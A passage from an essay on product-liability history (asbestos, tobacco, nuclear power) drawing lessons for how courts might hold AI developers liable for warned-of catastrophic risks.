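After *Borel*, asbestos companies still persuaded some juries that they had only recently learned of the danger. Ron Motley, a South Carolina lawyer, was losing cases for this reason, according to Reuters' *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019). In 1978 he found a list of evidence from another worker's lawsuit on file in Newark, New Jersey. The list led him to the papers of Sumner Simpson, who had run the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan from the 1930s until his death in the 1950s.

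The Third Circuit's *Threadgill v. Armstrong World Industries Inc* (1991) traces the history of the roughly 6,000 documents. Simpson kept them in a company vault. In 1969 they were moved to a closet in the office of his son, who had also become president. In 1974 they went to the company's director of environmental affairs, who told the son that they were relevant to asbestos disease. The company's lawyers received them in 1977 because a plaintiff had demanded documents.

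In the best-known exchange, from the fall of 1935, the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Simpson whether she could finally publish something about controlling the dust, and reminded him that he had always asked her to print nothing about asbestosis. Simpson forwarded her letter to Vandiver Brown, the attorney for Johns-Manville, commenting that "the less said about asbestosis, the better off we are". (Reuters and several court opinions have "asbestos" here, which makes the remark slightly less damning.) Brown agreed that "the minimum of publicity" would best serve their interests.

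One federal judge thought Simpson might have meant only that the industry should avoid discussing British findings until it had finished its own survey, which the letter does mention. But in 1941 Brown was still writing to Simpson about the magazine, and expected that after hearing from him the editor would leave out a review of a book on asbestos and lung disease. Another judge, in a ruling quoted by Common Dreams (2024), saw "a conscious effort by the industry in the 1930s to downplay" the danger "for fear of the promotion of lawsuits". If he was right, the companies kept quiet partly because they feared lawsuits, and their silence later made them liable.

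Courts disagreed for more than a decade about whether juries could see the letters. Some judges doubted the letters were authentic, because some of them had no letterhead and the company had stored them in a closet. Others thought letters about factory workers had too little to do with shipyard workers. In *Jackson v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp* (1985), the Fifth Circuit overturned an earlier decision by three of its judges to exclude the letters. In *Threadgill*, where a jury had found for the defense without seeing the letters, the Third Circuit ordered a new trial. Proving what Amodei said in a recorded interview will not require testimony from a records custodian.

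The industry had been lobbying for a law that would have made the government pay some workers' claims. The bill never advanced, and a former congressional aide told Reuters that the papers had undercut it by showing what the companies had known for decades.

Motley's search would probably fail today. Reuters reports that corporate lawyers reacted to asbestos and later product cases by campaigning for secrecy. A 1984 Supreme Court decision helped make it routine for judges to keep evidence exchanged before trial confidential. Since 2000, federal rules have also kept most of that material out of public court files. Such orders don't cover an executive's public warning, which makes the warning more useful to other plaintiffs and to legislators. But internal documents are often better evidence of which precautions a company considered and rejected, and outsiders are now less likely to see them.

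### From knowledge to punishment

The letters most clearly affected punitive damages, for which plaintiffs had to prove what the companies actually knew. James Fischer, a plaintiff in the Supreme Court of New Jersey case *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp* (1986), had bagged and ground asbestos between 1938 and 1945 for a company that bought it from Johns-Manville. The jury awarded him and his wife $91,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, including $240,000 against Johns-Manville.

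Fischer's lawyers also read the jury written answers in which Johns-Manville conceded that, by the early 1930s, it had known about asbestosis among workers exposed to high levels of raw fiber. Minutes of a 1933 meeting with Raybestos recorded a "past policy of keeping this matter confidential". The state's high court adopted the account of the appeals court, which called the Simpson correspondence perhaps the most damning evidence of all. An admission did change the outcome here, but the company was legally compelled to make it, some fifty years after it learned of the hazard.

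Johns-Manville argued that compensation was punishment enough. The court replied that a company aware of a danger can build the expected compensation into its price. Suppose two companies each sell a million bags of insulation and will each eventually owe injured workers $10 million. The company that knows of the danger adds $10 to the price of every bag, so its customers cover the damages, while the company that doesn't know has to pay out of its own funds. Without punitive damages, the company that concealed the danger would be better off financially.

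The weakness of this reasoning is that thousands of people were suing the same companies, so every dollar of punitive damages for an early plaintiff could mean less compensation for a later one. *Punitive Damages in Asbestos Personal Injury Litigation* (Behrens and Silverman, 2011) reports that the judge managing the federal asbestos cases began in 1991 to set punitive claims aside while compensation claims went ahead, hoping to slow the bankruptcies and protect payments to the sick. Judges would face even more pressure to do this after a catastrophe, so evidence that a developer knew the danger could matter least in the worst disaster.

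### The Johns-Manville bankruptcy

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, which halted new claims against it. By then it was a defendant in more than 11,000 cases, and the New Jersey court cited an estimate that 11 to 13 million workers had been exposed to asbestos. The reorganization created a trust to pay victims, including those who had not yet fallen ill. The trust began paying claims in 1988 and soon ran short of money. It cut its payments to 10% of each claim's value in 1995 and to 5% in 2001.

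Other companies followed, including Raybestos. RAND, a research institute, estimated that by the end of 2002 about 730,000 people had filed claims and that companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion, of which claimants kept well under half. It also counted at least 73 bankruptcies. Reuters reported that the trusts set up by bankrupt companies had paid out more than $30 billion by 2019.

Hiller, a scholar at the University of North Carolina, rejects critics' view that the Johns-Manville bankruptcy was an escape from justice. Large companies can postpone liability and sometimes avoid it, but they are the only likely source of money for people who fall ill decades later, and a company that survives can keep funding a trust. Even so, the Johns-Manville trust's payments show how little a valid claim may be worth when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Congress confronted this problem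 in advance with nuclear power.

The lawsuits cost the companies enormous sums, but it is less clear that they changed the companies' conduct. Johns-Manville's first warning labels appeared nine years before *Borel*. The Center for Public Integrity (2013) reports that Georgia-Pacific had removed asbestos from its wall-finishing compound by 1977, a year before Motley found the letters. New medical research, the federal workplace safety law of 1970 and the first lawsuits could each have contributed to these changes.

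### People who cannot choose

About forty years passed between Johns-Manville's discovery of the danger and the *Borel* decision, partly because asbestos diseases develop slowly and partly because the companies' silence kept workers from suspecting anything. Courts helped late plaintiffs by starting the deadline for a lawsuit when the disease became apparent instead of when the worker breathed the dust, but nobody could sue until someone fell ill. Failure-to-warn claims against OpenAI over its chatbot follow the same pattern, with identifiable users and specific injuries. Nobody would be alive to sue after an extinction, and a person who only faces a higher chance of dying in an AI catastrophe has no comparable claim today.

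A more basic difficulty is that warnings may not reach bystanders. In *Borel*, the judges based the duty to warn on the idea that an insulation worker "has a right to decide whether to expose himself to the risk". Many people who breathed asbestos never had that choice. In a case against the oil company Unocal, the Supreme Court of California described a scaffolder named Kinsman, who built platforms for other trades at a refinery and breathed the dust that insulators made. He did not work with the insulation himself, so he might never have seen even a frank label on the package.

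AI developers' warnings leave bystanders in a similar position, and nearly everyone is a bystander in the catastrophes that AI executives describe. A user can read about a model's dangers and decide to stop using it, but a patient has no such choice when a criminal uses the model to plan an attack that disables the hospital's computer systems. Better wording in the user agreement would not help the patient.

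The duty to warn also did not require asbestos companies to stop selling. The *Borel* court accepted that the usefulness of asbestos insulation might outweigh its danger and justify selling it, provided that workers knew the risk. Bystanders need a claim about how the company acted, such as negligence or public nuisance, under which a court can ask whether the company should have built the product differently or kept it off the market.

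## Tobacco: warnings that protected the companies

Every pack of cigarettes sold in the United States since January 1966 has carried a health warning. For about thirty years the warning helped the manufacturers in court more than it hurt them. Juries could blame smokers for ignoring it, and federal law stopped many smokers from arguing that the companies should have warned them more strongly. The companies' heavy losses began in the 1990s, after leaked files showed that they had privately believed much of what they publicly denied.

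### A label that Congress wrote

In 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General, the federal government's senior public health official, concluded that smoking was a serious enough hazard to need remedial action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, then drafted a rule requiring every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Congress asked the FTC to wait, and in July 1965 passed a milder law that required packs to carry the words "Caution: cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health". The law also barred anyone from requiring a different health statement on packs or any health statement in advertisements.

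In 1969 Congress banned broadcast advertising of cigarettes and changed the label to "Warning: the Surgeon General has determined that cigarette smoking is dangerous to your health". It also barred the states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of correctly labeled cigarettes. The new label was hardly an admission by the companies, since it attributed the finding to the Surgeon General, and they could still tell reporters that the science was unsettled.

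The 1965 labeling law looked like a defeat for the industry at the time, according to Dahiya and Yermack's *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* (1999). Smokers had been suing since 1954, but the companies do not seem to have argued that the law protected them from damages until the 1980s, in the case of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker.

### Smokers who knew the risk

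The companies already had a good defense in *assumption of risk*, the rule against claims by people who knowingly and unreasonably accepted a danger. After 1966, their lawyers could use the warning on the pack to prove that a smoker knew of the danger.

The companies combined this defense with a strategy of exhausting plaintiffs. Smokers filed more than 100 suits after 1954 and dropped most of them. The companies contested every claim whatever the cost and investigated each plaintiff's habits and medical history. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds boasted that the company had won by making its opponents spend all their money.

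Cipollone began smoking in 1942, sued in 1983 and died of lung cancer in 1984. After a four-month trial, the jury found that Liggett, one of three manufacturers she had sued, should have warned her before 1966. It also found that Liggett had broken an *express warranty*, a promise about its product, by advertising its cigarettes as safe. But it decided that she had knowingly accepted the danger and was 80% responsible for her own illness, so her estate received nothing. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 for the broken warranty. This was the first verdict the industry had lost, but an appeals court ordered a new trial on several issues, and the family eventually dropped the case for lack of money.

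Clarence Borel had never learned how dangerous asbestos dust was, but Cipollone had gone on smoking after the warnings appeared.

The companies argued that smokers had chosen the risk, so they had to deny that nicotine was addictive. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018), a study of the industry's archives, quotes an internal memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, warning that the industry "can't defend smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'". A frank warning about addiction would have weakened the defense that warnings about cancer had helped.

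### What the labeling law blocked

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule lawyers call *pre-emption*. Most injury claims arise under state law, so the companies argued that the federal labeling laws of 1965 and 1969 barred Cipollone's. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1965 law blocked no damages claims. For the 1969 law, the Court asked whether each claim depended on a state-imposed duty about advertising or promotion that was based on smoking and health.

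| What the smoker alleges | Result under the 1969 law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The advertising needed more or clearer warnings | Blocked | The state would be requiring a warning |
| The advertising undermined the official warning | Blocked | Forbidding reassurance is the reverse side of requiring a warning |
| The company tested or researched its product carelessly | Allowed | The duty does not concern advertising |
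| The company broke a promise | Allowed | The company, not the state, imposed the duty |
| The company lied, or hid facts it had to disclose outside its advertising | Allowed | The duty not to deceive is a general one |
| Companies conspired to deceive | Allowed | The same |

Six justices agreed that the law blocked some claims and seven that it allowed others, though no more than four shared the same reasoning about the 1969 law. The companies conceded that this law generally allowed claims that they should have used a demonstrably safer design, but Cipollone's design claims had already failed in the trial court on other grounds.

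After *Cipollone*, smokers usually lost if they argued that the companies should have warned them better, but they could go to trial if they argued that the companies had lied, so lawyers had a strong reason to look for lies. In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), smokers accused Philip Morris of fraudulently implying that "light" cigarettes were less harmful. A trial judge treated the claim as a complaint about inadequate warnings and threw it out, but the Supreme Court allowed it to proceed.

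Pre-emption came from the statute, not the warning itself. An AI developer that voluntarily publishes warnings may be able to argue that its users accepted the risk, but it cannot claim that federal law blocks users' suits unless Congress passes something like the 1969 clause.

### The industry's private view

British industry scientists toured North American laboratories in 1958 and reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed smoking causes lung cancer. The Washington Post Magazine (1999) quotes both their report and William Farone, a scientist Philip Morris recruited in the 1970s. Most of his work there was trying to make cigarettes safer, and he said the accepted premise was that the product "had to be made less toxic".

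In April 1994 the chief executives of the American tobacco companies swore before a congressional subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Later that year, research papers became public showing that one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, had known that it was. A paralegal had taken the papers, and a copy arrived unsolicited at the office of Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco. In August 1996 a Florida jury awarded a smoker $750,000 in the first injury trial to admit the papers as evidence.

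The papers helped tobacco plaintiffs in roughly the way the Sumner Simpson letters had helped asbestos workers. They mattered even more in tobacco cases because plaintiffs had to overcome the defense that a label had warned them, and evidence of deception was the surest way to do it.

### Liggett breaks ranks

Liggett had about 2% of the American cigarette market. Its parent, Brooke Group, had $407 million of long-term debt and earned $14 million in 1995 before interest, tax and depreciation. According to PBS, Bennett LeBow, who controlled both companies, calculated that Liggett would go bankrupt if any one of the five states then suing the industry won. He settled with those states in March 1996.

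A year later LeBow made a bigger deal. On March 20, 1997, Liggett acknowledged that smoking causes cancer and heart disease, that nicotine is addictive and that the industry marketed cigarettes to minors. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* called the admission unprecedented. LeBow also agreed to hand over documents, let employees testify freely and help the states pursue his competitors. The states wanted the admission for its own sake. Christine Gregoire, Washington's attorney general, said in *Precedent-setting tobacco settlement announced* (1997) that one goal of her lawsuit was to make the industry tell the truth.

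In return, the 22 states accepted $25 million and up to a quarter of Liggett's pretax profits for 25 years. The parent company barely broke even, so that share was worth very little.

Dahiya and Yermack measured investors' reactions by taking each company's share-price change over three days, from the day before an announcement to the day after, and subtracting the change in the S&P 500. The difference is an estimate of the news's effect on the share price.

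| Event | Brooke Group | Average of Philip Morris, RJR-Nabisco and Loews |
|---|---|---|
| Liggett admits and settles, March 1997 | +20.3% | −6.4% |
| Press reports industry-wide talks, April 1997 | −5.1% | +4.3% |
| Industry announces a first national settlement, June 1997 | −10.0% | −2.8% |
| Senate committee backs a harsher bill, April 1998 | −6.0% | −7.1% |
| Final settlement with 46 states, November 1998 | +70.0% | +2.0% |

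Liggett's announcement added about $16 million to Brooke Group's value and removed about $12 billion from its rivals'. These figures combine the effect of the confession with the effects of everything that came with it. Investors probably cared much more about the documents and the cooperation than about the admission that smoking causes cancer, which the Surgeon General had reported 33 years earlier. Brooke Group's shares were also thinly traded and volatile.

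Liggett's largest payoff came in November 1998, when Philip Morris paid $300 million for three of its brands, far more than their sales could justify. The brands had a combined market share of 0.18%. Liggett's earlier deals gave it looser marketing rules and lower payments than the other companies were about to accept, so it could have undercut them. The states would not sign with the industry until somebody removed that threat. A dollar invested in Brooke Group in August 1995 had become $4.35 by September 1999, compared with $1.71 for Philip Morris and $2.28 for the S&P 500.

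LeBow also tried to settle every present and future claim by individual smokers for $10 million and a small share of profits, but an adverse ruling in August 1999 put that plan in doubt. Insurers barely reacted to his confession. Business Insurance's *Tobacco company breaks ranks* (1997) reported that many had refused to cover tobacco claims since the early 1960s. The industry therefore lost that coverage when the government acknowledged the danger, decades before any company did.

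In signaling theory terms, Liggett's admission was costly mainly to other companies. A profitable manufacturer with little debt would have had far more to lose by making the same admission, so Liggett's was informative about LeBow's finances but weak evidence of a change of heart.

### Philip Morris's website

Philip Morris was much larger and moved more cautiously. In October 1997 it told a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions" and promised to stop debating the subject in public, though it kept the right to do so in litigation. In September 1999 the federal government sued the major companies for racketeering. Several weeks later Philip Morris put up a website where it described the overwhelming medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases, and accepted that smoking is addictive "as that term is most commonly used today".

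Philip Morris's website reported the consensus on smoking, but the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Statement* (1999) complained that the company had nowhere said it agreed. A year later, under pressure, the company changed the text to say that it agreed. The Christian Science Monitor's *A cigarettemaker's admission* predicted that opposing lawyers would quote the site in future lawsuits.

Executives had also concluded that admitting the danger would help them in lawsuits. Elias and colleagues identified two reasons. Smokers would find it harder to win damages if the company had told them that smoking was dangerous and addictive. And the company argued that the racketeering law allowed a finding of liability only if fraud was likely to continue, and that the new website would rule that out.

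The admission changed little in ordinary injury cases. Friedman (2005), a lawyer at Northeastern University, pointed out that while Philip Morris was advertising its website on television, its attorneys were still telling courts that nobody had proved smoking causes disease. In 2000, Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids objected that a Philip Morris executive had conceded before the World Health Organization that cigarettes cause fatal diseases but had denied any responsibility for them. Those two claims are consistent if the smoker took the risk.

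### The 1998 settlement and who paid for it

Starting with Mississippi in May 1994, states sued the companies to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers through public health programs. The companies could not easily argue that the plaintiffs had accepted the risk of smoking, because the plaintiffs were states rather than smokers.

The first national deal, in June 1997, would have cost the industry $368.5 billion over 25 years and banned class actions, in which one suit decides the claims of many people. The deal needed an act of Congress, but senators raised the price to $516 billion and the companies withdrew. In November 1998 they signed the *Master Settlement Agreement* with 46 states instead. They agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their marketing, and smokers kept the right to sue.

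The states demanded money for the harm caused by smoking, but much of the pressure to settle came from evidence of deception, which had made the companies' defenses look far less secure. No court decided how much of the settlement was due to the harm and how much to the deception.

Smokers paid a large part of the settlement's cost. The settlement tied the companies' payments to the number of cigarettes they sold, so each company faced a similar cost per pack and could raise prices with little risk that its main rivals would undercut it. Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon (2004), in *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry*, put the cost in 1999 at 40 cents a pack. The price after coupons and promotions rose by 64 cents.

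Americans bought 408 billion of the industry's cigarettes in 1999, about 10% fewer than the year before, and 390 billion in 2002, but domestic profits recovered to roughly their level before 1997. An investment of $100 in tobacco shares at the start of 1999 was worth $162 at the end of 2002, while the same investment in the S&P 500 was worth $73. This comparison favors tobacco because the period includes a crash in technology stocks, and Sloan and colleagues concede that tobacco shares might have done better without the litigation. The industry's spending on advertising and promotion rose from $7.4 billion in 1998 to $11.4 billion in 2001, and the growth came from coupons and other discounts.

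*Litigation and the value of tobacco companies*, an event study by the same researchers (Sloan, Trogdon and Mathews, 2005), found that bad news from court pushed tobacco shares down, but that afterwards the shares moved less closely with the rest of the market. That could have lowered the return investors demanded by at least 2.2%, which makes it cheaper for a company to raise money. So the settlement left the companies looking safer to shareholders than before.

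### Engle and the limits of a class action

Jury verdicts frightened investors more than confessions did. After an Oregon jury ordered Philip Morris to pay $81 million to a smoker's family in March 1999, the company's shares fell 14.6% in two days. Shares in R.J. Reynolds' parent company fell almost as much, though it was not the defendant.

A much bigger case, *Engle*, was already under way in Florida on behalf of several hundred thousand smokers. In 2000 the jury awarded them $145 billion in punitive damages, more than two-thirds of what 46 states had agreed to accept over 25 years. An appeals court reversed the award, and in July 2006 the Florida Supreme Court refused to reinstate it, as CSP Daily News' *Cigarette makers lose lawsuit* reported. The court also ended the class action because each smoker's illness and choices were different, but it let class members sue individually and rely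 on several of the jury's findings.

The jury had found that the cigarettes were defective and unreasonably dangerous, and that the companies had concealed what they knew. The second finding was especially useful against the argument that smokers knew the risk, because a smoker can reply that the companies had hidden how large it was.

### The racketeering judgment

The federal government's case against the major tobacco companies was about deception. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had violated the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law Congress aimed at organized crime, by conspiring for decades to mislead the public about smoking. Selling cigarettes was legal even though they were lethal, and she did not order the companies to stop.

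Philip Morris admitted on its website that smoking kills, but it was still found liable. Liggett had also admitted this, but Kessler left it out of her order because it had withdrawn from the conspiracy in 1997, had helped investigators and held only 2.4% of the market, according to Oncology NEWS International's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*. Liggett was probably treated differently because it had also opened its files and testified against its former allies, which is much harder to fake than an admission on a website.

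In the *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*, Kessler required the other companies to publish corrective statements on five subjects:

- the health effects of smoking
- the addictiveness of smoking and nicotine
- the lack of any significant benefit from "light" and "low tar" cigarettes
- the way the companies designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine
- the health effects of second-hand smoke

The judge ordered the companies to put the statements on their websites, in packs and shops, in full-page Sunday newspaper advertisements and on prime-time television. She also banned words such as "light" and "mild", and required them to keep their internal documents online until 2016.

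The companies paid no fine. A 2005 appeals ruling had limited the racketeering law to remedies that prevent future violations, so Kessler could not order them to give up past profits. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reports that the government had once demanded $130 billion for programs to help people quit, but had cut its demands to $14.5 billion by the end of the case. Kessler refused that as well. One financial analyst called the decision a complete win "from a business perspective". The companies then fought over the wording of the statements for so long that the first newspaper and television versions did not run until November 2017, more than fifty years after the first warning label.

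### If the company has always warned

Kessler's main remedy was to make the companies publicly admit what they had known privately. A court could hardly order Amodei or Altman to admit the risk of extinction, since both have already done so many times. A developer with a long record of warnings is hard to accuse of concealing the general danger. In the tobacco cases, that accusation was the plaintiffs' best way to overcome the protection the warning label gave the companies.

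A company can warn of a danger and still deceive people about particulars. Packs of "light" cigarettes carried a government warning, but smokers could still sue over the word "light". Similarly, an AI developer could tell the truth about extinction risk but mislead people about how well its safeguards work or what its tests found. A broken promise about those safeguards could also support a claim, as the promises in Liggett's advertising did.

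In a claim about design, the plaintiff argues that the company could have sold a safer product, and doesn't need to prove deception. An admission helps to show that the company knew why a safer product was needed. Anthropic has sold the same underlying model as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and as Mythos, with fewer. If somebody used Mythos to cause harm, a plaintiff could offer Fable 5 as proof that a safer design was feasible. Anthropic would reply that defenders need the full capability to find and repair weaknesses, and a court would have to weigh that benefit against the danger.

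The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Boy Who Cried Vape* (2024) recounts that the tobacco companies kept disputing the harm from second-hand smoke after acknowledging in 1999 that smoking causes lung cancer. Whatever their reasons, the distinction made legal sense. They could argue that a smoker had known the danger, but they had no such answer for a flight attendant who had spent years breathing other people's smoke. In an AI catastrophe, nearly everyone would be in the flight attendant's position, because they never chose the risk.

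## Nuclear power and recombinant DNA: hazards acknowledged before any disaster

Nuclear companies in the 1950s and molecular biologists in the 1970s are a closer parallel to AI developers than asbestos and cigarette makers, who played down the danger of products that were already killing people. Both groups spoke openly about a catastrophe that had not happened. The nuclear companies asked Congress to limit what they would have to pay if one did, and Congress agreed. The biologists paused some of their own experiments until they had settled on safety rules.

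### Reactors that nobody could fully insure

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power, until then a government monopoly, to private companies. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that it was "entirely possible for damage to exceed the corporate assets" of any contractor or insurer. *Insuring Against Catastrophe* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1985) also quotes the company's research director, who testified that good design could make a serious accident less likely but could never rule one out.

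The executives had a reason to say this. McCune wanted the government to cover losses above what private insurers would pay, and the worse an accident could be, the stronger his case was. Representative Chet Holifield was mystified that companies which had campaigned for private atomic power were now "putting their big toe in the water" and asking for an incentive.

The insurers' behavior was better evidence of the danger, since they had to decide how much of their own money to risk. Ten insurance executives obtained security clearances and studied the records of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In June 1955 they reported that the potential catastrophe was remote but more serious than anything then known in industry. By May 1956, insurers had formed three pools that together expected to offer $60 million to $65 million of cover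 per installation. They had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million. The new cover was still far too little for a catastrophe, and Anthropic now expects the same problem with catastrophic AI incidents. The insurers also insisted that any license to run a reactor require strict safety standards.

### The worst case on paper

While considering a liability bill, the Joint Committee asked for an estimate of how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared the estimate, and the AEC published it in 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740). WASH-740 assumed a typical reactor in a typical location. In its worst case, the reactor suddenly lost its coolant, and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives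 the estimates for that case as up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the AEC polled experts and put the probability of a major accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Taken at face value, the estimate implies an average property loss of only $7,000 a year for each reactor, which a company could easily afford, even though no company could survive the accident itself.

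In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update. Because reactors had grown, the projected harm rose to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage. The AEC hoped that a low probability would put these numbers in context. One contractor, using very limited data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which allowed for up to two a year among 1,000 reactors. A second method gave odds so small that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

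The AEC did not publish the update. Johnson (1990), in *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act*, reports that in June 1965 the AEC told the Joint Committee only that the damage would be no less than in the earlier study and could be substantially more. That summer the Senate voted without debate to extend the industry's liability protection, and the House then passed the extension by 337 votes to 30. The working papers came out in 1973.

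The AEC had reason to regret its earlier candor. Its chairman in the early 1970s, Dixy Lee Ray, called WASH-740 an "albatross around our necks", and Time magazine thought the study had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument had. The AEC faced little threat of liability, unlike the AI developers Ramakrishnan worries about, but the public's reaction seems to have been enough to make it secretive.

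In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen of MIT to estimate accident probabilities properly. His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace how failures of individual pumps, valves and power supplies could combine to cause a disaster. Strong criticism from reviewers led the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reject part of the study in 1979, but the study had identified weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that year. AI developers have no comparable list of components whose failure rates they could combine to estimate the probability of losing control of their systems.

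### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the liability bill, the Price-Anderson Act, in September 1957. Each reactor operator had to buy the $60 million of insurance then available. The government would pay up to $500 million more, and nobody owed victims anything beyond the $560 million total, which was 8% of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case. The Joint Committee's executive director, James Ramey, told Johnson he had proposed $500 million as a compromise between the industry, which wanted unlimited government cover, and members of Congress who wanted none.

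Congress later moved most of the burden from taxpayers to the industry. Since 1975, if an accident at one reactor causes more damage than its insurance covers, the owners of all the others must contribute. The totals below are the limits on liability for a single accident.

| Year | Private insurance | Contributions from reactor owners | Federal government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
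| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million | $105 million | $560 million |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.0 billion | None | $15.5 billion |

Under the Price-Anderson Act, all nuclear operators must help pay for an accident at any one reactor if the damage exceeds that reactor's insurance. They contribute up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors. With the insurance at the accident site and a possible 5% surcharge, just over $16 billion is available (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Each operator therefore has a financial incentive to care about its competitors' safety, an incentive AI developers currently lack. Congress has extended the Act to the end of 2065.

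The system has never faced a severe test. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, well within the first layer of cover. The 2011 Fukushima accident caused more than $200 billion of damage. The American fund would have covered about 8% of that, roughly the same share as in 1957. Congress has committed only to consider further relief for victims if damage exceeds the limit.

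### *Duke Power*

In 1973 an environmental group, a labor union and 40 people living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas sued to have the Act declared unconstitutional. They first had to show that the Act was causing them harm. As evidence, they could use testimony from industry representatives, who had told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that they would not take part in nuclear power without a limit on liability. The trial judge relied heavily on this testimony in finding that Duke Power would probably not complete the plants without the Act. In 1977 he struck down the limit, a ruling summarized in Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977).

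In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court agreed that the plaintiffs could sue but upheld the cap. The trial judge had objected that $560 million bore no rational relation to the possible losses. Chief Justice Burger replied that any figure would be arbitrary in that sense. He considered an accident with losses above the cap extremely unlikely, and Congress had promised to take whatever action was necessary if one happened.

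The trial judge had also found that victims got nothing in return for losing their right to full compensation. Burger answered that they got a guaranteed fund and would not need to prove fault, because companies had to give up their legal defenses after a major accident. Without the Act, victims might have won a judgment against a utility that had already run out of money.

The finding most relevant to AI was that the cap encouraged irresponsibility. Burger rejected it because the Act left the demanding licensing process unchanged, and because a utility that had an accident would still suffer huge losses of its own and might go bankrupt. A similar cap for AI developers would be harder to defend for the first reason, since no American agency licenses frontier models the way the NRC licenses reactors.

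### Is the cap a subsidy?

Holifield dissented from the original bill because he thought it subsidized the industry, though he changed his mind in the 1960s. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, tells people to check their home insurance for the clause that excludes nuclear accidents. A reactor's neighbors therefore carry a risk that the operator doesn't pay for and that they can't insure against.

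The government defends the Act by arguing that it has cost the public almost nothing. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) note in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress for the NRC, that federal coverage for large reactors effectively ended in 1982, when the industry's own fund exceeded the original cap.

But a guarantee can be valuable even if nobody ever claims on it. Suppose an accident on the scale of Fukushima would cause $184 billion of damage above the cap. If each reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident per year, the cap is worth $184,000 a year per reactor, well below the average insurance premium of about $1.1 million for a single-reactor site. At one in 10,000, it is worth $18.4 million. The cap is a subsidy either way, but its size depends on a probability that nobody knows well.

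The nuclear companies' acknowledgement did lead to a kind of accountability. They must hold a license, buy insurance and help pay for the damage from one another's accidents. In exchange, they received what they most wanted, a limit on their liability.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Even without an act of Congress capping its liability, a company can never pay more than it has. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that cannot pay for the worst outcomes will tend to spend too little on avoiding them.

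Suppose an AI developer worth $1.75 trillion plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion.

But the developer can lose at most everything it has, so the most it can expect to pay is

0.01 × $1.75 trillion = $17.5 billion.

If a safeguard that removed the risk cost $30 billion, society would want the developer to buy it, but a developer that cared only about its own money would not buy it.

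Shavell also showed that the choice of legal rule matters. Suppose a different safeguard costs $12 billion and halves the risk, preventing $50 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The safeguard would cut its expected payments from $17.5 billion to $8.75 billion, which is less than a $12 billion saving, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts would treat the safeguard as reasonable care, the developer would buy it because doing so would save the full $17.5 billion. Negligence works better here, but only if a court can later work out which safeguard was missing.

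### Punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

Nobody can collect damages for an extinction, or for a disaster that bankrupts the developer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, therefore wants courts to add punitive damages for the larger risk when a smaller accident looks as though it could have been far worse. In an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he gives the example of a system that injured someone but also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity.

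With a world population of eight billion, those risks amount to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the expected deaths total $81 billion. A developer that expected to pay this would have a strong reason to wait for better safety methods. The government would not need to know in advance which methods work, which Weil thinks is the main advantage of liability over regulation, since even the leading labs do not know how to build safe systems.

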